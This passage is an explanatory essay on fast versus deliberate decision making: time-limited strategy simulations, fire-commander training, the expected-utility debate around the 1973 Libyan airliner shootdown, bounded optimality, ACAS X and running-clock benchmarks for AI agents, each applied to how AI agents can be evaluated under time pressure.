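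Evaluators can run the same comparison on an AI agent by giving it each case twice, once with a very short time limit and once with a long one, and scoring both actions. If the scores are about equal, the agent loses little by acting at once. The two runs should be separate, because a language model that has already written an answer may spend its remaining time justifying it.

### Why a careful comparison can fail when it is cut short

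More thinking can also make a choice worse if time runs out at the wrong moment. Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied this with a computer simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986) and also published the simulation as a journal article in 1988.

Suppose an ambulance crew has to choose between three hospitals. It rates each one from 0 to 10 on three attributes, and some attributes matter more than others.

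| | Closeness (weight 6) | Surgical team (weight 3) | Free beds (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| Hospital B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 51 |
| Hospital C | 9 | 6 | 3 | 75 |

In a full weighing, the crew scores one hospital at a time. For hospital A, they read three ratings, multiply each by its weight (6 × 3, 3 × 9 and 1 × 9), and add the results. If each reading, multiplication and addition counts as one operation, scoring a hospital takes eight. Comparing the three totals takes two more, so the crew correctly chooses C after 26 operations.

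Now suppose the crew has time for only 15 operations. It finishes A and is still working on B when time runs out. A is the only hospital with a total, so the crew goes to A.

A much simpler rule is to choose the hospital with the best rating on the most important attribute. The crew reads three ratings, compares them twice, and chooses C after five operations.

Payne and colleagues score a choice by how much it improves on a random one:

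Relative accuracy = (value of the choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

A random choice here is worth 60 on average. The simple rule scores 1, and the interrupted weighing scores (54 − 60) / (75 − 60) = −0.4, which is worse than guessing. The low score is partly bad luck, since the crew would have chosen correctly if C had come first. But if the hospitals come in a random order, choosing the only one with a total is the same as choosing at random, however carefully the crew worked out that total.

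The simple rule can also pick the worst option. If all three attributes mattered equally, A would be the best hospital and C the worst, but the rule would still choose C.

In their simulation, Payne and colleagues tested ten rules on thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They limited the rules to 150, 100 or 50 operations. A rule that ran out of operations chose the best option it had found so far, if any, and otherwise picked at random from the options it had not yet rejected. The table gives the relative accuracy of five of the rules, averaged over the four kinds of problem.

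| Rule | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Choose the best on the most important attribute | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Reject options that fall short on the most important attribute, then the next, and so on | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Add up the ratings and ignore the weights | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Take the first option that is acceptable on every attribute | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

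Weighing everything was the best of these rules when 150 operations were allowed, but the limit affected it by far the most. It needed about 400 operations to finish the largest problems. The one-attribute rule needed about 170, so it did not always finish within 50 either. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure it is important to look at all the options quickly, even if only on a few attributes.

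No rule was best on every kind of problem. The rule that ignores the weights scored 0.72 with only 50 operations when the weights were similar and some options were worse than another option in every respect, but it scored as low as 0.18 on other kinds of problem.

The poor result in the last row of the table may not count against the recognition-primed decision model, in which experts also take the first acceptable option. The simulation presented its options in no useful order, whereas an expert's first idea comes from experience. The rule is probably only as good as the process that decides which option comes first, so an inexperienced agent that follows it may do little better than chance.

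Payne and colleagues also tested people, who chose between four gambles either with no time limit or within 15 seconds. In a pilot study, people without a limit had taken about 50 seconds. Those with 15 seconds looked at about 17 pieces of information per choice instead of about 36, and spent less time on each. In the first half of the experiment, their relative accuracy was 0.33, compared with 0.63 for choices without a limit. In the second half, it was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without. People seem to have learned to use the 15 seconds well, so testing only an agent's first few attempts under a new limit may underrate the agent.

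The simulation suggests checking what happens when a language-model agent that compares options in writing runs out of time. The agent might write 300 tokens about its first option and never reach the others. Its reasoning may not reveal this problem, because every sentence about the first option could be correct. Evaluators can look for it by changing the order of the options and seeing whether the choice changes too.

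### Training fire commanders to check

Adding a short check to a fast decision might catch some mistakes without the delay of a full comparison. The psychologist and fire officer Sabrina Cohen-Hatton tested one such check with her colleague Rob Honey.

She and her colleagues had first studied helmet-camera recordings of UK commanders at 33 real incidents. After taking in information, the commanders were more likely to act directly than to state a plan. This supports the American fire officers' accounts without relying on anyone's memory, though a camera can't record a plan that the commander doesn't say aloud.

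*Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, by Cohen-Hatton and Honey, describes experiments in which commanders received about an hour of training. One group had standard training. The other learned to ask, before acting, what the goal was, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. To answer the second question, a commander has to state an expectancy.

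The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents, including a house fire with a child trapped inside. The researchers timed the commanders' responses to unexpected events, such as news that the child was in a different room.

| Setting | Commanders | Average response after standard training | Average response after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
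| Training ground, without fire | 10 | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Burning building | 24 | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the training did not generally reduce the commanders' ability to respond quickly. That is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the figures for the burning building are compatible with anything from a slight gain in speed to a delay of about two and a half seconds. Such a delay would be too long for a driverless car, though probably not for a fire commander.

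The training clearly changed what the commanders did. In all three settings, those trained to check were more likely to state a plan before acting. In the burning building, they also anticipated how the fire would develop about five times as often as the others. Some of the change may have been in what they said aloud, since the training had them practise explaining their actions. Stating a plan is still useful to a crew that has to carry it out.

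Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that the experiments did not measure whether the commanders made better decisions. Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* reports that the findings nevertheless transformed the UK's national guidance for incident command.

Commanders may also fail to deliberate when they most need to. UK guidance lets them depart from standard procedures in unusual situations. In simulated incidents, *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* found that commanders used this discretion more in a scenario where the guidance did not allow it than in one where it did. The two scenarios also caused different levels of stress, which may explain the result. If so, telling commanders when to think harder may not be enough.

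An AI agent could run through the same three questions, but how long this takes depends on its design. If it needs 60 tokens to write its answers, it would exceed the tightest budget in the Frogger experiments before choosing a move. An evaluator should therefore test the agent with and without the questions, under the time limit it will face in use, and score its actions as well as its speed.

### When fast judgement deserves trust

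Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition seemed to work. They spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

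Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, because buildings usually show some sign before they collapse. The care of newborn babies does too, since experienced nurses could sometimes detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests did, and interviewers later worked out which cues they were using. Kahneman and Klein think that nobody can develop real skill at predicting the price of individual stocks, because any reliable public cue would already have affected the price.

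Regularity does not mean certainty. A good poker player often loses a hand, but the better bets still pay off over time.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who would develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself.

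Confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Similarly, *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (2022) suggests that a gap between how well fire personnel understand a situation and how well they think they do may help explain errors by well-trained staff.

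People can also be skilled at one part of a job and not another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail, so a forecaster's overall expertise does not make their hail forecasts trustworthy.

When these conditions are met, a fast judgement is likely to be better than a guess, but not necessarily as good as a slower one. Chess meets the conditions about as well as any activity, and the grandmasters still played much better when they had three minutes.

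### Applying the conditions to a trained model

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people and fairly simple statistical formulas, so it takes some inference to apply their conditions to a modern AI model, such as one that might choose hospitals for ambulance patients within two seconds.

The environment is regular enough only if the information available in those two seconds predicts what will happen to the patient. The developer can check this by testing the model on cases from after its training period. If neither the model nor anything else can predict the outcomes much better than chance, more training on the same information is unlikely to help. Such a model might still be worth using. Kahneman and Klein find that in unpredictable environments, formulas often beat people because formulas use weak cues consistently, though they still make many mistakes.

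Evaluators should count a model's practice separately for each kind of case. A model trained on two million ambulance journeys may have had only 40 from accidents with dozens of casualties, and its average score will be almost no guide to its performance on those. Evaluators need the number of training examples and the test results for each kind, and they need to know whether any test cases were in the training data. Simulated examples count as practice only if the simulator reproduces the important cues accurately.

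Models usually get plenty of feedback in training, but it may be about the wrong thing. If the developer rewarded the model for matching what dispatchers chose, it has learned to imitate dispatchers, including their mistakes. If the developer rewarded short journey times, the model may have learned to ignore the surgical team. The training records should therefore show what the developer rewarded and how soon after the decision the result was measured.

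The typhoid doctor's problem could arise here too. If the model sends patients it classifies as hopeless to a hospital without a surgeon, more of them will die. If the developer then trains the next version on those deaths, that version will learn that such patients are hopeless. To detect this, the evaluator needs to know what happened to similar patients who went elsewhere.

A model's confidence deserves no more trust than a person's until someone has tested it, but a model's is easier to test. If the model gives a 95% probability of success in each of 1,000 cases, about 950 should succeed. If only 800 do, the model is overconfident. The test needs to use the same two-second limit and include unfamiliar cases, because a model can be well calibrated on ordinary journeys but badly wrong about a chemical spill.

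Good training records can also go out of date. If a hospital closes its burns unit, a choice that used to be right can become dangerous. Kahneman and Klein recommend that people keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but they warn that supervisors tend to become passive when an algorithm is in charge. So besides checking the model's monthly error rate, the evaluator might ask how often its supervisors overrule it, and might plant a few obviously bad choices to see whether they notice.

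## The dispute over expected utility as the standard

Payne, Bettman and Johnson could score every choice in their simulation because they had given each option a value in advance. An evaluator looking back at a real emergency has no such values and usually relies on expected utility instead. By this standard, a choice was good if no other option had a higher expected utility given the information available at the time. Many naturalistic researchers think this is the wrong standard for people who must decide quickly. Their dispute with decision theorists matters for AI because engineers can build the expected utility calculation into a machine.

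### The rule and the case for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the rule in this form:

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

P is an option, each x is a result it might have, p is the probability of that result, and u is how much the decision maker values it. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people choose as if they were maximising such a sum, provided their preferences meet these conditions:

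- Ordering: the person can compare any two options, and the preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out results that are infinitely bad.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.

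These conditions concern the pattern of a person's choices, so meeting them requires no arithmetic, and a fire commander could do it by habit.

The best argument for the standard is that it separates the quality of a choice from luck. Someone who stakes $10 on a fair coin for a chance to win $100 has made a good bet, even if they lose. Judging only the bet gives an evaluator some protection against outcome bias. The standard also makes disagreements more specific. If two people disagree about whether an officer should have fired, they can check whether they differ over how likely an attack was or over how bad each mistake would have been.

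### Beach and Lipshitz's objections

In the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue against using expected utility theory as the standard for human decisions. They accept that it describes an ideal decision maker, but object to treating human choices as mistakes just because they depart from it. Studies had found that executives trained in the theory and given software to apply it still rarely used it. Beach and Lipshitz suspect that the theory doesn't fit the executives' work, whereas most decision theorists would blame the executives.

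One of their objections, which they take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, is that most decisions are not much like gambles. A gambler places a bet and waits for the result, but a manager who launches a product can still change the price, fix a fault or withdraw it, and a fire commander can order another hose. Much of the skill of managers and commanders lies in influencing what happens after the choice. This is a fair objection to treating an emergency as one bet, but it is weaker against versions of expected utility theory that evaluate a whole sequence of actions, including what the agent would do after each development.

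They also argue that an average means little for a choice that someone makes only once. A gamble with a 50% chance of $250 has an expected value of $125, but nobody who plays it once will receive $125. They cite an experiment by Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar, who asked people to choose between gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Expected value per play |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of $100 | $99 |
| 50% chance of $250 | $125 |

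When people would play the chosen gamble ten times, 71% chose the one with the higher expected value, compared with about 57% when they would play it only once.

The difference makes sense. Anyone who plays the riskier gamble once has an even chance of getting nothing. Over ten plays, it pays at least $1,000 about 83% of the time, and the safer gamble can never pay more than $1,000.

But the experiment tested expected value in dollars, whereas the theory concerns expected utility, and most people value their first $100 more than their second. Suppose someone values a sum of money at its square root. One play of the safer gamble is worth 9.9 to them, and one play of the riskier gamble is worth 7.9. Ten plays are worth about 31.5 and 34.9 respectively. This person would switch to the riskier gamble for ten plays, as some people in the experiment evidently did, and would maximise expected utility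 both times.

The objection also has less force for most AI agents than for people. A commander may face only one oil tank fire in a career, but a developer can install the same driving software in thousands of cars. The average is then close to what the public will experience.

Finally, Beach and Lipshitz object that nobody has shown that people get better results by following the theory. They complain that it "merely addresses the question of making decisions correctly", which is not the same as making correct decisions. They say its supporters take it on faith that a proper process will produce better results in the long run. They point to studies, including the simulation by Payne and colleagues, in which simpler methods did as well or better under short deadlines.

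Those results count against expecting a commander to do the full expected utility calculation at a fire. They are still compatible with using expected utility to score choices, because Payne and colleagues ranked the simpler methods by the theory's own measure, the value of the options chosen.

### What has to come before the calculation

Gary Klein took the criticism further in his 2001 essay *The Fiction of Optimization*. He argued that finding the best option requires conditions that seldom hold in the field, such as clear, quantifiable goals and a situation that doesn't change while the options are compared. If those conditions don't hold, an evaluator who calls a commander's choice suboptimal is comparing it with an answer that nobody could have worked out.

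The psychologist Schwartz makes a similar argument about everyday life in *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, an essay from a 2025 book he wrote with the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei. In one example, a trip to the beach is worth 100 if the day is sunny and 10 if it rains, so an 80% chance of sun gives an expected utility of 82. Before calculating this, somebody has to decide which alternatives to consider, what counts as part of the decision, and why a sunny beach is worth 100. Schwartz argues that the theory gives little help with these judgments, although they require most of the thinking.

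Orasanu and Connolly made much the same point about the laundry-chute fire, where the hard part was working out what kind of fire it was. An evaluator who starts with a list of options and probabilities has already done that part for the commander.

### The Libyan airliner

Beach and Lipshitz's main case is the shooting down of Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114 on February 21, 1973. The Israeli air force commander, Mordechai Hod, later explained his decision in a talk, and they contrast his account with the one a decision theorist would give.

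The Boeing 727 was flying from Benghazi to Cairo when it went off course. The Aviation Safety Network, whose account draws on the international investigation, reports that the crew announced they were passing a radio beacon when they were about 94 miles beyond it. The captain and the flight engineer discussed the problem in French, which the co-pilot barely understood. The plane then crossed the Gulf of Suez into the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel occupied at the time, and headed for an Israeli air base. Israel sent up two F-4 fighters.

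Israeli intelligence had warned that terrorists might hijack an airliner and blow it up over a city or a military site. Hod tried to work out whether this was the plane.

| What Hod learned | How he interpreted it | What later accounts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The plane approached the air base, then turned west | The captain knew where he was and was trying to escape | The captain took the base for a military airfield near Cairo and went to look for the civilian one |
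| The fighter pilots could see no passengers | Someone had ordered all the window shades down | One of the pilots did not know whether curtains were the reason, and there was a sandstorm |
| The plane ignored hand signals and warning shots | The captain had something to hide | The captain thought the fighters were Egyptian and friendly |

Hod said that his uncertainty shrank with each event until none was left. He reasoned that no captain with passengers would take such risks, so this one had to have a very good reason not to land. After telephoning the chief of staff, Hod ordered the fighters to force the plane down. Beach and Lipshitz conclude that he was acting on what seemed to him "a sure thing" rather than making a bet. His reading of the situation led him to one action, so he wasn't comparing two. They write that, to a large degree, there was no decision in the classical sense.

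They report that only one of the 113 people on board survived, which is wrong. The Aviation Safety Network counts 108 deaths and five survivors, and The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2010) also gives five survivors, including the co-pilot. Early news reports gave lower death tolls. JTA's *Israel to Pay Families of Those Who Died in Libyan Plane Crash*, published within days, refers to 106 victims, presumably because some of the injured died later. The mistake may come from confusing passengers with crew, since in Ynetnews' *It's been haunting me for 50 years*, the pilot who fired on the plane calls the co-pilot the only crew member who survived.

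Hod told reporters at the time, "We thought at first it was a navigational mistake", according to JTA's *Hod Pilot Acted Consistently in a Most Suspicious Manner*. He seems to have started with the right explanation and abandoned it as the plane kept ignoring signals, whereas in Klein's version the general failed to think of an innocent one.

The pilot who fired, Yiftah Zemer, was much less certain. He told an audience some 50 years later that when the order came to shoot the plane down, he answered, "Wait a moment." He had a gut feeling that it was a misunderstanding, and thought the crew were lost. But an Egyptian missile radar had locked onto his fighter, and he assumed the air force commander had information he lacked. He signalled once more, got no response, and fired. After a disaster, people can easily remember doubts they didn't have at the time, so his account needs some caution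 too.

Zemer also described what the chief of staff, David Elazar, told him about the telephone call. Elazar said he had gone two days without sleep and was dozing off when Hod rang. He told Hod that he was too exhausted to follow and would back whatever Hod decided. If so, Hod had Elazar's support but did not get a second opinion from him.

### Putting a number on certainty

A decision theorist could reply that Hod did make a bet but didn't recognize it as one because he felt certain. If he was certain that the plane was hostile, he was in effect giving the alternative a probability of zero, which nothing he knew justified.

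Some invented figures show how far short of certainty the evidence might have fallen. Suppose that 200 lost airliners enter the area for every 10 hostile ones, and that 90% of hostile crews would ignore signals to land, compared with 10% of lost crews. Nine hostile planes and 20 lost ones would then ignore the signals, so 31% of the planes that ignored them (9 of 29) would be hostile. If the intelligence warning meant only 50 lost planes for every 10 hostile ones, the figure would rise to 64%.

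Hod mentioned that Egyptian missiles had destroyed an Ethiopian airliner a few months earlier, after it strayed into the country's missile defences. This was some evidence that airline captains do get lost, but Hod took it as a reason why no captain would fly there by mistake.

Whether 64% is enough depends on how many deaths each mistake would cause. Suppose that shooting would kill everyone on board, and that a hostile plane would have no innocent people in it. Shooting an innocent plane would then kill 113 people. If sparing a hostile plane would lead to 1,000 deaths on average, because it was heading for Tel Aviv, shooting saves lives overall once the probability of hostility exceeds about 10%. If sparing it would lead to 20 deaths, because it was leaving and might come back another day, the threshold is 85%.

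By the time Zemer fired, the airliner was flying west towards Egypt. He thought it might still attack an Israeli control post in the Sinai, but Hod himself explained that the plane was trying to get away, and told reporters that "we had to know what was going on." So even if Zemer was right that the plane was hostile, it is far from clear that he should have fired. He seems to have let his certainty about who was on board settle the separate question of how much harm the plane could still do.

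These figures do not prove that Hod chose badly, but his critics and defenders can use figures like them to find out where they disagree. In another chapter of the same book, Marvin Cohen suggests that the information Hod had, his efforts to get more, and the harm a terrorist attack could do might have justified the conclusion that the plane was hostile. Hod was also trying to force a landing, and the better the chance of a safe landing, the lower the threshold for firing.

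Naturalistic researchers could answer that asking Hod for a probability would have achieved nothing, because he would have said 100%. They may be right about Hod that afternoon, but someone who also asked Zemer would have heard a much lower figure, and the disagreement would have been a good reason to hesitate. Checking an AI agent's stated probabilities against the results would also expose misplaced certainty.

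### Doherty's defence of the laboratory

Klein and colleagues' book includes a critique by Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist at Bowling Green State University, who argued that naturalistic researchers had dismissed older work too quickly.

He thinks it is a mistake to reject experiments for being artificial. Mendel cross-bred peas, and Watson and Crick built models of molecules, but they were studying something important about life outside the laboratory. Every science leaves things out, because researchers cannot study everything at once. A theory that ignores office politics or noise on the radio may still be right about how people neglect base rates, such as how often planes get lost.

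Doherty also thinks the two sides face unequal tests. The slightest deviation refutes a theory that predicts two measurements will match perfectly, while almost any connection supports a theory that predicts only that they will be related somehow. Critics rejected expected utility because people's choices depart from it, then supported their own models with results that were merely better than chance and that many other explanations could also have produced.

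Doherty's most serious complaint is that naturalistic decision making is "simply silent on what constitutes an error." A researcher who compares choices with expected utility has a standard, even if it is a poor one. Doherty asks how a researcher without any standard would know that a fire commander had decided well. Other contributors had suggested that people's decisions are generally adequate, and he answers with counterexamples, including people who live on flood plains without insurance and women who stay with men who abuse them. The lack of a standard for error is a problem for anyone who wants to use the fireground interviews to evaluate AI.

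He admits his own side's weaknesses. He believes formal decision analysis helps with some problems, but doesn't know whether it works in any ultimate sense, or how to find out. The main evidence seems to be satisfied customers, which he notes is also the evidence for psychoanalysis. For about 20 years, he had asked graduate students to analyse an important choice of their own. Almost all reported that laying out the problem had helped, and that they had made up their minds before doing any calculations. That fits Schwartz's view that most of the work comes before the calculations.

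Doherty does not think an officer should calculate expected utilities while deciding whether to fire, and his example is the Soviet fighter that shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. But he thinks expected utility theory might well help a government decide whether to have missile bases that automatically shoot at any plane overhead, or help a city decide where to put a fire station. Officials have weeks or months to make such choices, which affect many later emergencies.

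Israel had missile bases of this kind in 1973. Hod mentioned that they would have destroyed the airliner automatically if it had passed over them, in which case nobody would have weighed the evidence. About six months earlier, Zemer had also helped write a procedure, code-named "Nightmare," for dealing with a hijacked airliner. It covered how fighter pilots should signal to a crew they could not reach by radio.

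An evaluator could apply expected utility to that procedure without asking what Hod should have calculated in the few minutes he had. The evaluator would estimate how often a lost crew would misunderstand the signals, what harm could result from letting a departing plane go, and whether a rule against firing on airliners that are flying away would save more lives than it lost. Israeli ministers had time to compare the options after the disaster. According to cabinet minutes declassified in 2023, they considered a standing order against shooting down civilian aircraft and rejected it.

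The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares expected utility to the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms determine which sums are right, but nobody would teach children to add by reciting them, or claim that children think in them. Similarly, expected utility might determine which choices are good without describing how experts choose or how they should go about choosing. Much of Beach and Lipshitz's evidence concerns how people choose, but their argument that emergencies are not gambles challenges the standard itself.

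### The best program for a given machine

Expected utility theory has trouble accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes, even when the agent is a machine. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, noticed the problem in 1967. If someone offers you a bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires you to bet as if you knew the digit, because it follows from things you already know. But working it out might cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that the theory could not take this into account without creating a paradox.

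In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian address the problem by evaluating programs instead of actions. They distinguish four standards, which a chess computer can illustrate.

| Standard | What it requires | The chess computer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every moment | It always plays the best move at once, which no real computer can do |
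| Calculative rationality | Eventually finding what was the best action when thinking began | It finds the best move long after it has lost on time |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of thinking and action for each decision | It also has to work out which lines are worth examining, which may be harder than choosing the move |
| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | It has the program that scores the most points against its opponents under tournament rules |

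The formula for bounded optimality is:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

E is the set of environments the machine may face. V is the average value of the program's results across those environments, weighted by the probability of each. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. The formula has no separate term for thinking time because a program that thinks too long gets worse results, which lowers V.

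The definition of bounded optimality does not specify how the program must work. Russell and Subramanian write that what counts at first is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all." A reactive agent could therefore be bounded-optimal, as could one that follows the recognition-primed decision model. The best program may also make mistakes that a slower one would avoid, so one bad action does not prove that the program is bad.

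The standard is hard to use as a practical test because an evaluator usually can't say how far an AI agent falls short of the optimum. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify the best one for chess. Comparing an agent with other programs that could run on the same hardware is more realistic.

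The mathematics becomes manageable in simple cases. Russell and Subramanian consider an automated mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the deadline is known, the best program is simply the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second costs the same amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest value of:

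quality − cost per second × seconds used

In one of their examples, the deadline is unknown and equally likely to come at any moment within 10 seconds. The machine has three procedures. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the machine runs them in order of speed, it has only the fast answer between seconds 2 and 7, and the medium answer after that. The value of running them in this order is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

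By the same arithmetic, the slow procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. An evaluator who tested the three procedures without a time limit would choose the slow one because it is the most accurate, even though it is not the best program here.

### When more thought is worth the delay

The rule for a constant loss per second also applies to a single choice between acting and thinking. Suppose an AI agent's right action is worth 100 and a wrong one 20. The agent is right 80% of the time if it acts at once and 95% of the time if it thinks for three seconds. Let c be the value lost with each second of delay.

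Act at once: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 20 = 84
Think first: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 3c = 96 − 3c

The extra thought adds 12 units before delay is counted, so it is worthwhile only if each second of delay subtracts less than 4 units. If each second subtracts 6, the agent that thinks first scores 78 and is the worse agent for that job, even though it makes far fewer mistakes than the agent that acts at once.

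Sometimes delay makes no difference until the opportunity disappears, as when a car reaches the point where it can no longer stop in time. Suppose the agent gets nothing if the opportunity disappears while it is thinking. Thinking is then worthwhile only if the chance of this happening within the three seconds is below 12.5%, since 0.875 × 96 = 84.

An agent could do better still by thinking only when delay does little harm. Suppose it loses 1 unit per second of delay in half of its cases and 7 units per second in the other half. It averages 84 units whether it always thinks or never does. If it could tell the two kinds of case apart instantly, it would average 88.5. But telling them apart also takes time, and if it takes more than about 1.1 seconds, the agent would do better to act at once every time. The "quick test" that Cohen and colleagues taught naval officers also takes time, so it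 needs to be very short.

An evaluator can measure most of the inputs to this calculation. They can get the two accuracy figures by running the agent with a short and a long time budget, and they can observe what happens in the test environment as the seconds pass. These tests don't supply the values of 100 and 20, which have to come from another source.

### ACAS X as a working example

Engineers can use expected utility without anyone having to calculate it in an emergency. For ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, a computer weighs the penalties in advance and stores the results in a table.

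Hod treated his reading of the situation as certain, but ACAS X does not have to do this with its own. Its sensors are imprecise, so it gives a probability to each of several possible situations and averages their penalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other aircraft is either flying level or descending:

| Instruction | Expected penalty if the other aircraft is level | Expected penalty if it is descending |
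|---|---|---|
| Climb | 15 | 15 |
| None | 2 | 60 |

If the probability that the other aircraft is descending is 10%, giving no instruction has an average penalty of 7.8 and is the better choice. If the probability is 40%, that average rises to 25.2 and the system should tell the pilot to climb, even though the other aircraft is still more likely to be level. A system that first chose the most likely situation and then looked up the response to it would give no instruction in both cases.

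The system also avoids some of Beach and Lipshitz's objections. Its calculation includes how each instruction changes the next second and what the system could do then, so it does not treat an encounter as a single bet. Averages are meaningful because the same table serves a great many flights. Kochenderfer and colleagues also tested the system in large numbers of simulated encounters, modelled on radar recordings of real traffic, and found that it was safer than the older system, TCAS, and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

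This is an evaluation of the policy. If one simulated encounter ends badly, the instruction may still have been right, because another instruction might have done worse over all the encounters that produce the same sensor readings. If the overall results are poor, the designers can change the penalties or the model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and have the computer produce a new table.

However, collision avoidance suits expected utility unusually well. There are only a few possible instructions, the physics of flight is well understood, and everybody agrees that a collision is bad. A fire commander has far more options, and nobody has a reliable model of how a warehouse fire will respond to them. The success of ACAS X is therefore good evidence that the critics were wrong to rule out expected utility for every fast decision, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a triage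 system or a general-purpose language-model agent.

### Who sets the values, and what the model leaves out

Even for ACAS X, somebody has to decide how many needless alerts are as bad as one near-collision. The decision is partly practical, because pilots who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. But it is also a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and nobody can derive that judgment from the mathematics. In the first section's invented example, the system advised a climb when disturbing the pilot had a value of −5. If that value were −40, the climb would score −50 and silence would score −40, so the same calculation would keep the system silent.

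The people who assign values to outcomes are often not the people at risk. The passengers on Flight 114 had no say in how Israel weighed their lives against the chance of catching a terrorist. A developer who sets the penalties for a delivery robot might give too much weight to late parcels and too little to frightened pedestrians. The robot could maximise expected utility and still behave badly. An evaluator who uses the developer's values will not notice the problem, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the values that other affected people would choose. If the same action comes out best each time, the disagreement doesn't matter much.

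Probabilities can be just as hard to defend. Schwartz writes that in many real situations, attaching them to outcomes is "at best wishful thinking and at worst sheer fantasy." The designers of ACAS X had radar recordings, but nobody in 1973 had data on how often a French captain would mistake Israeli fighters for Egyptian ones while his co-pilot struggled to follow the conversation. Bounded optimality has the same problem. Its formula requires a probability for every environment the machine may meet, so a program that is optimal by the formula may do something terrible in an environment that was left out.

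Hod could have avoided complete certainty without imagining the conversation in the cockpit, by reserving some probability for explanations he had not thought of. A designer can do the same for an AI agent, and can give it a safe fallback. But expected utility theory does not determine how large the reserve should be. An agent with too little in reserve will be as certain as Hod was, while too much may make it hesitate in ordinary emergencies that it understands.

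## Tests of AI agents against a running clock

An AI agent that thinks for far too long in an emergency can still get full marks on most tests, because the test pauses until the agent answers. Such tests measure how well an agent chooses when delay has no consequences.

Counting the time a model spends reasoning can lower its score sharply. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 50 tasks, of which 20 were games and 30 were jobs on simulated websites, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when they paused while it reasoned, but only 14% when they kept running.

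### How the clock works

Most tests with a running clock work like the Frogger game. The environment moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. If the agent hasn't, the program records no action or applies a default one.

Suppose the environment moves every 50 tokens and an agent writes 150 tokens before choosing. The agent has no action ready after 50 or 100 tokens, so the environment moves twice before it acts. Unless the agent reads the new states as they arrive, its choice is based on a state that is two steps old.

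The result of a timed test can depend on what the agent does by default when it runs out of time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games for testing agents. In two of them, an agent that runs out of time keeps moving in its last direction, and in the third it stands still. Doing nothing would have been right for the Cruise robotaxi once it had stopped, but it would have kept the Waymo car in Santa Monica moving at 17 mph. An evaluator should set the test's default to match what the real system does when its software has no answer ready, or the test may make a slow agent look safer than it is.

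The evaluator also has to choose between counting tokens and counting seconds. A clock in seconds includes the effect of computer and network speed, which matters to users but can change from day to day. A clock in tokens removes this effect, but it treats a huge model and a small one as equally fast. Wen and colleagues also warn that models split text into tokens differently, so comparing them on a token clock may be unfair. Seconds seem better for approving a particular system, and tokens for testing whether an agent uses its time well.

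A delay caused by a server failure should not count as hesitation on either clock. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for agents in changing environments, handles this by pausing the environment while the model responds and then advancing it by a matching amount of time.

### A fast model and a slow one together

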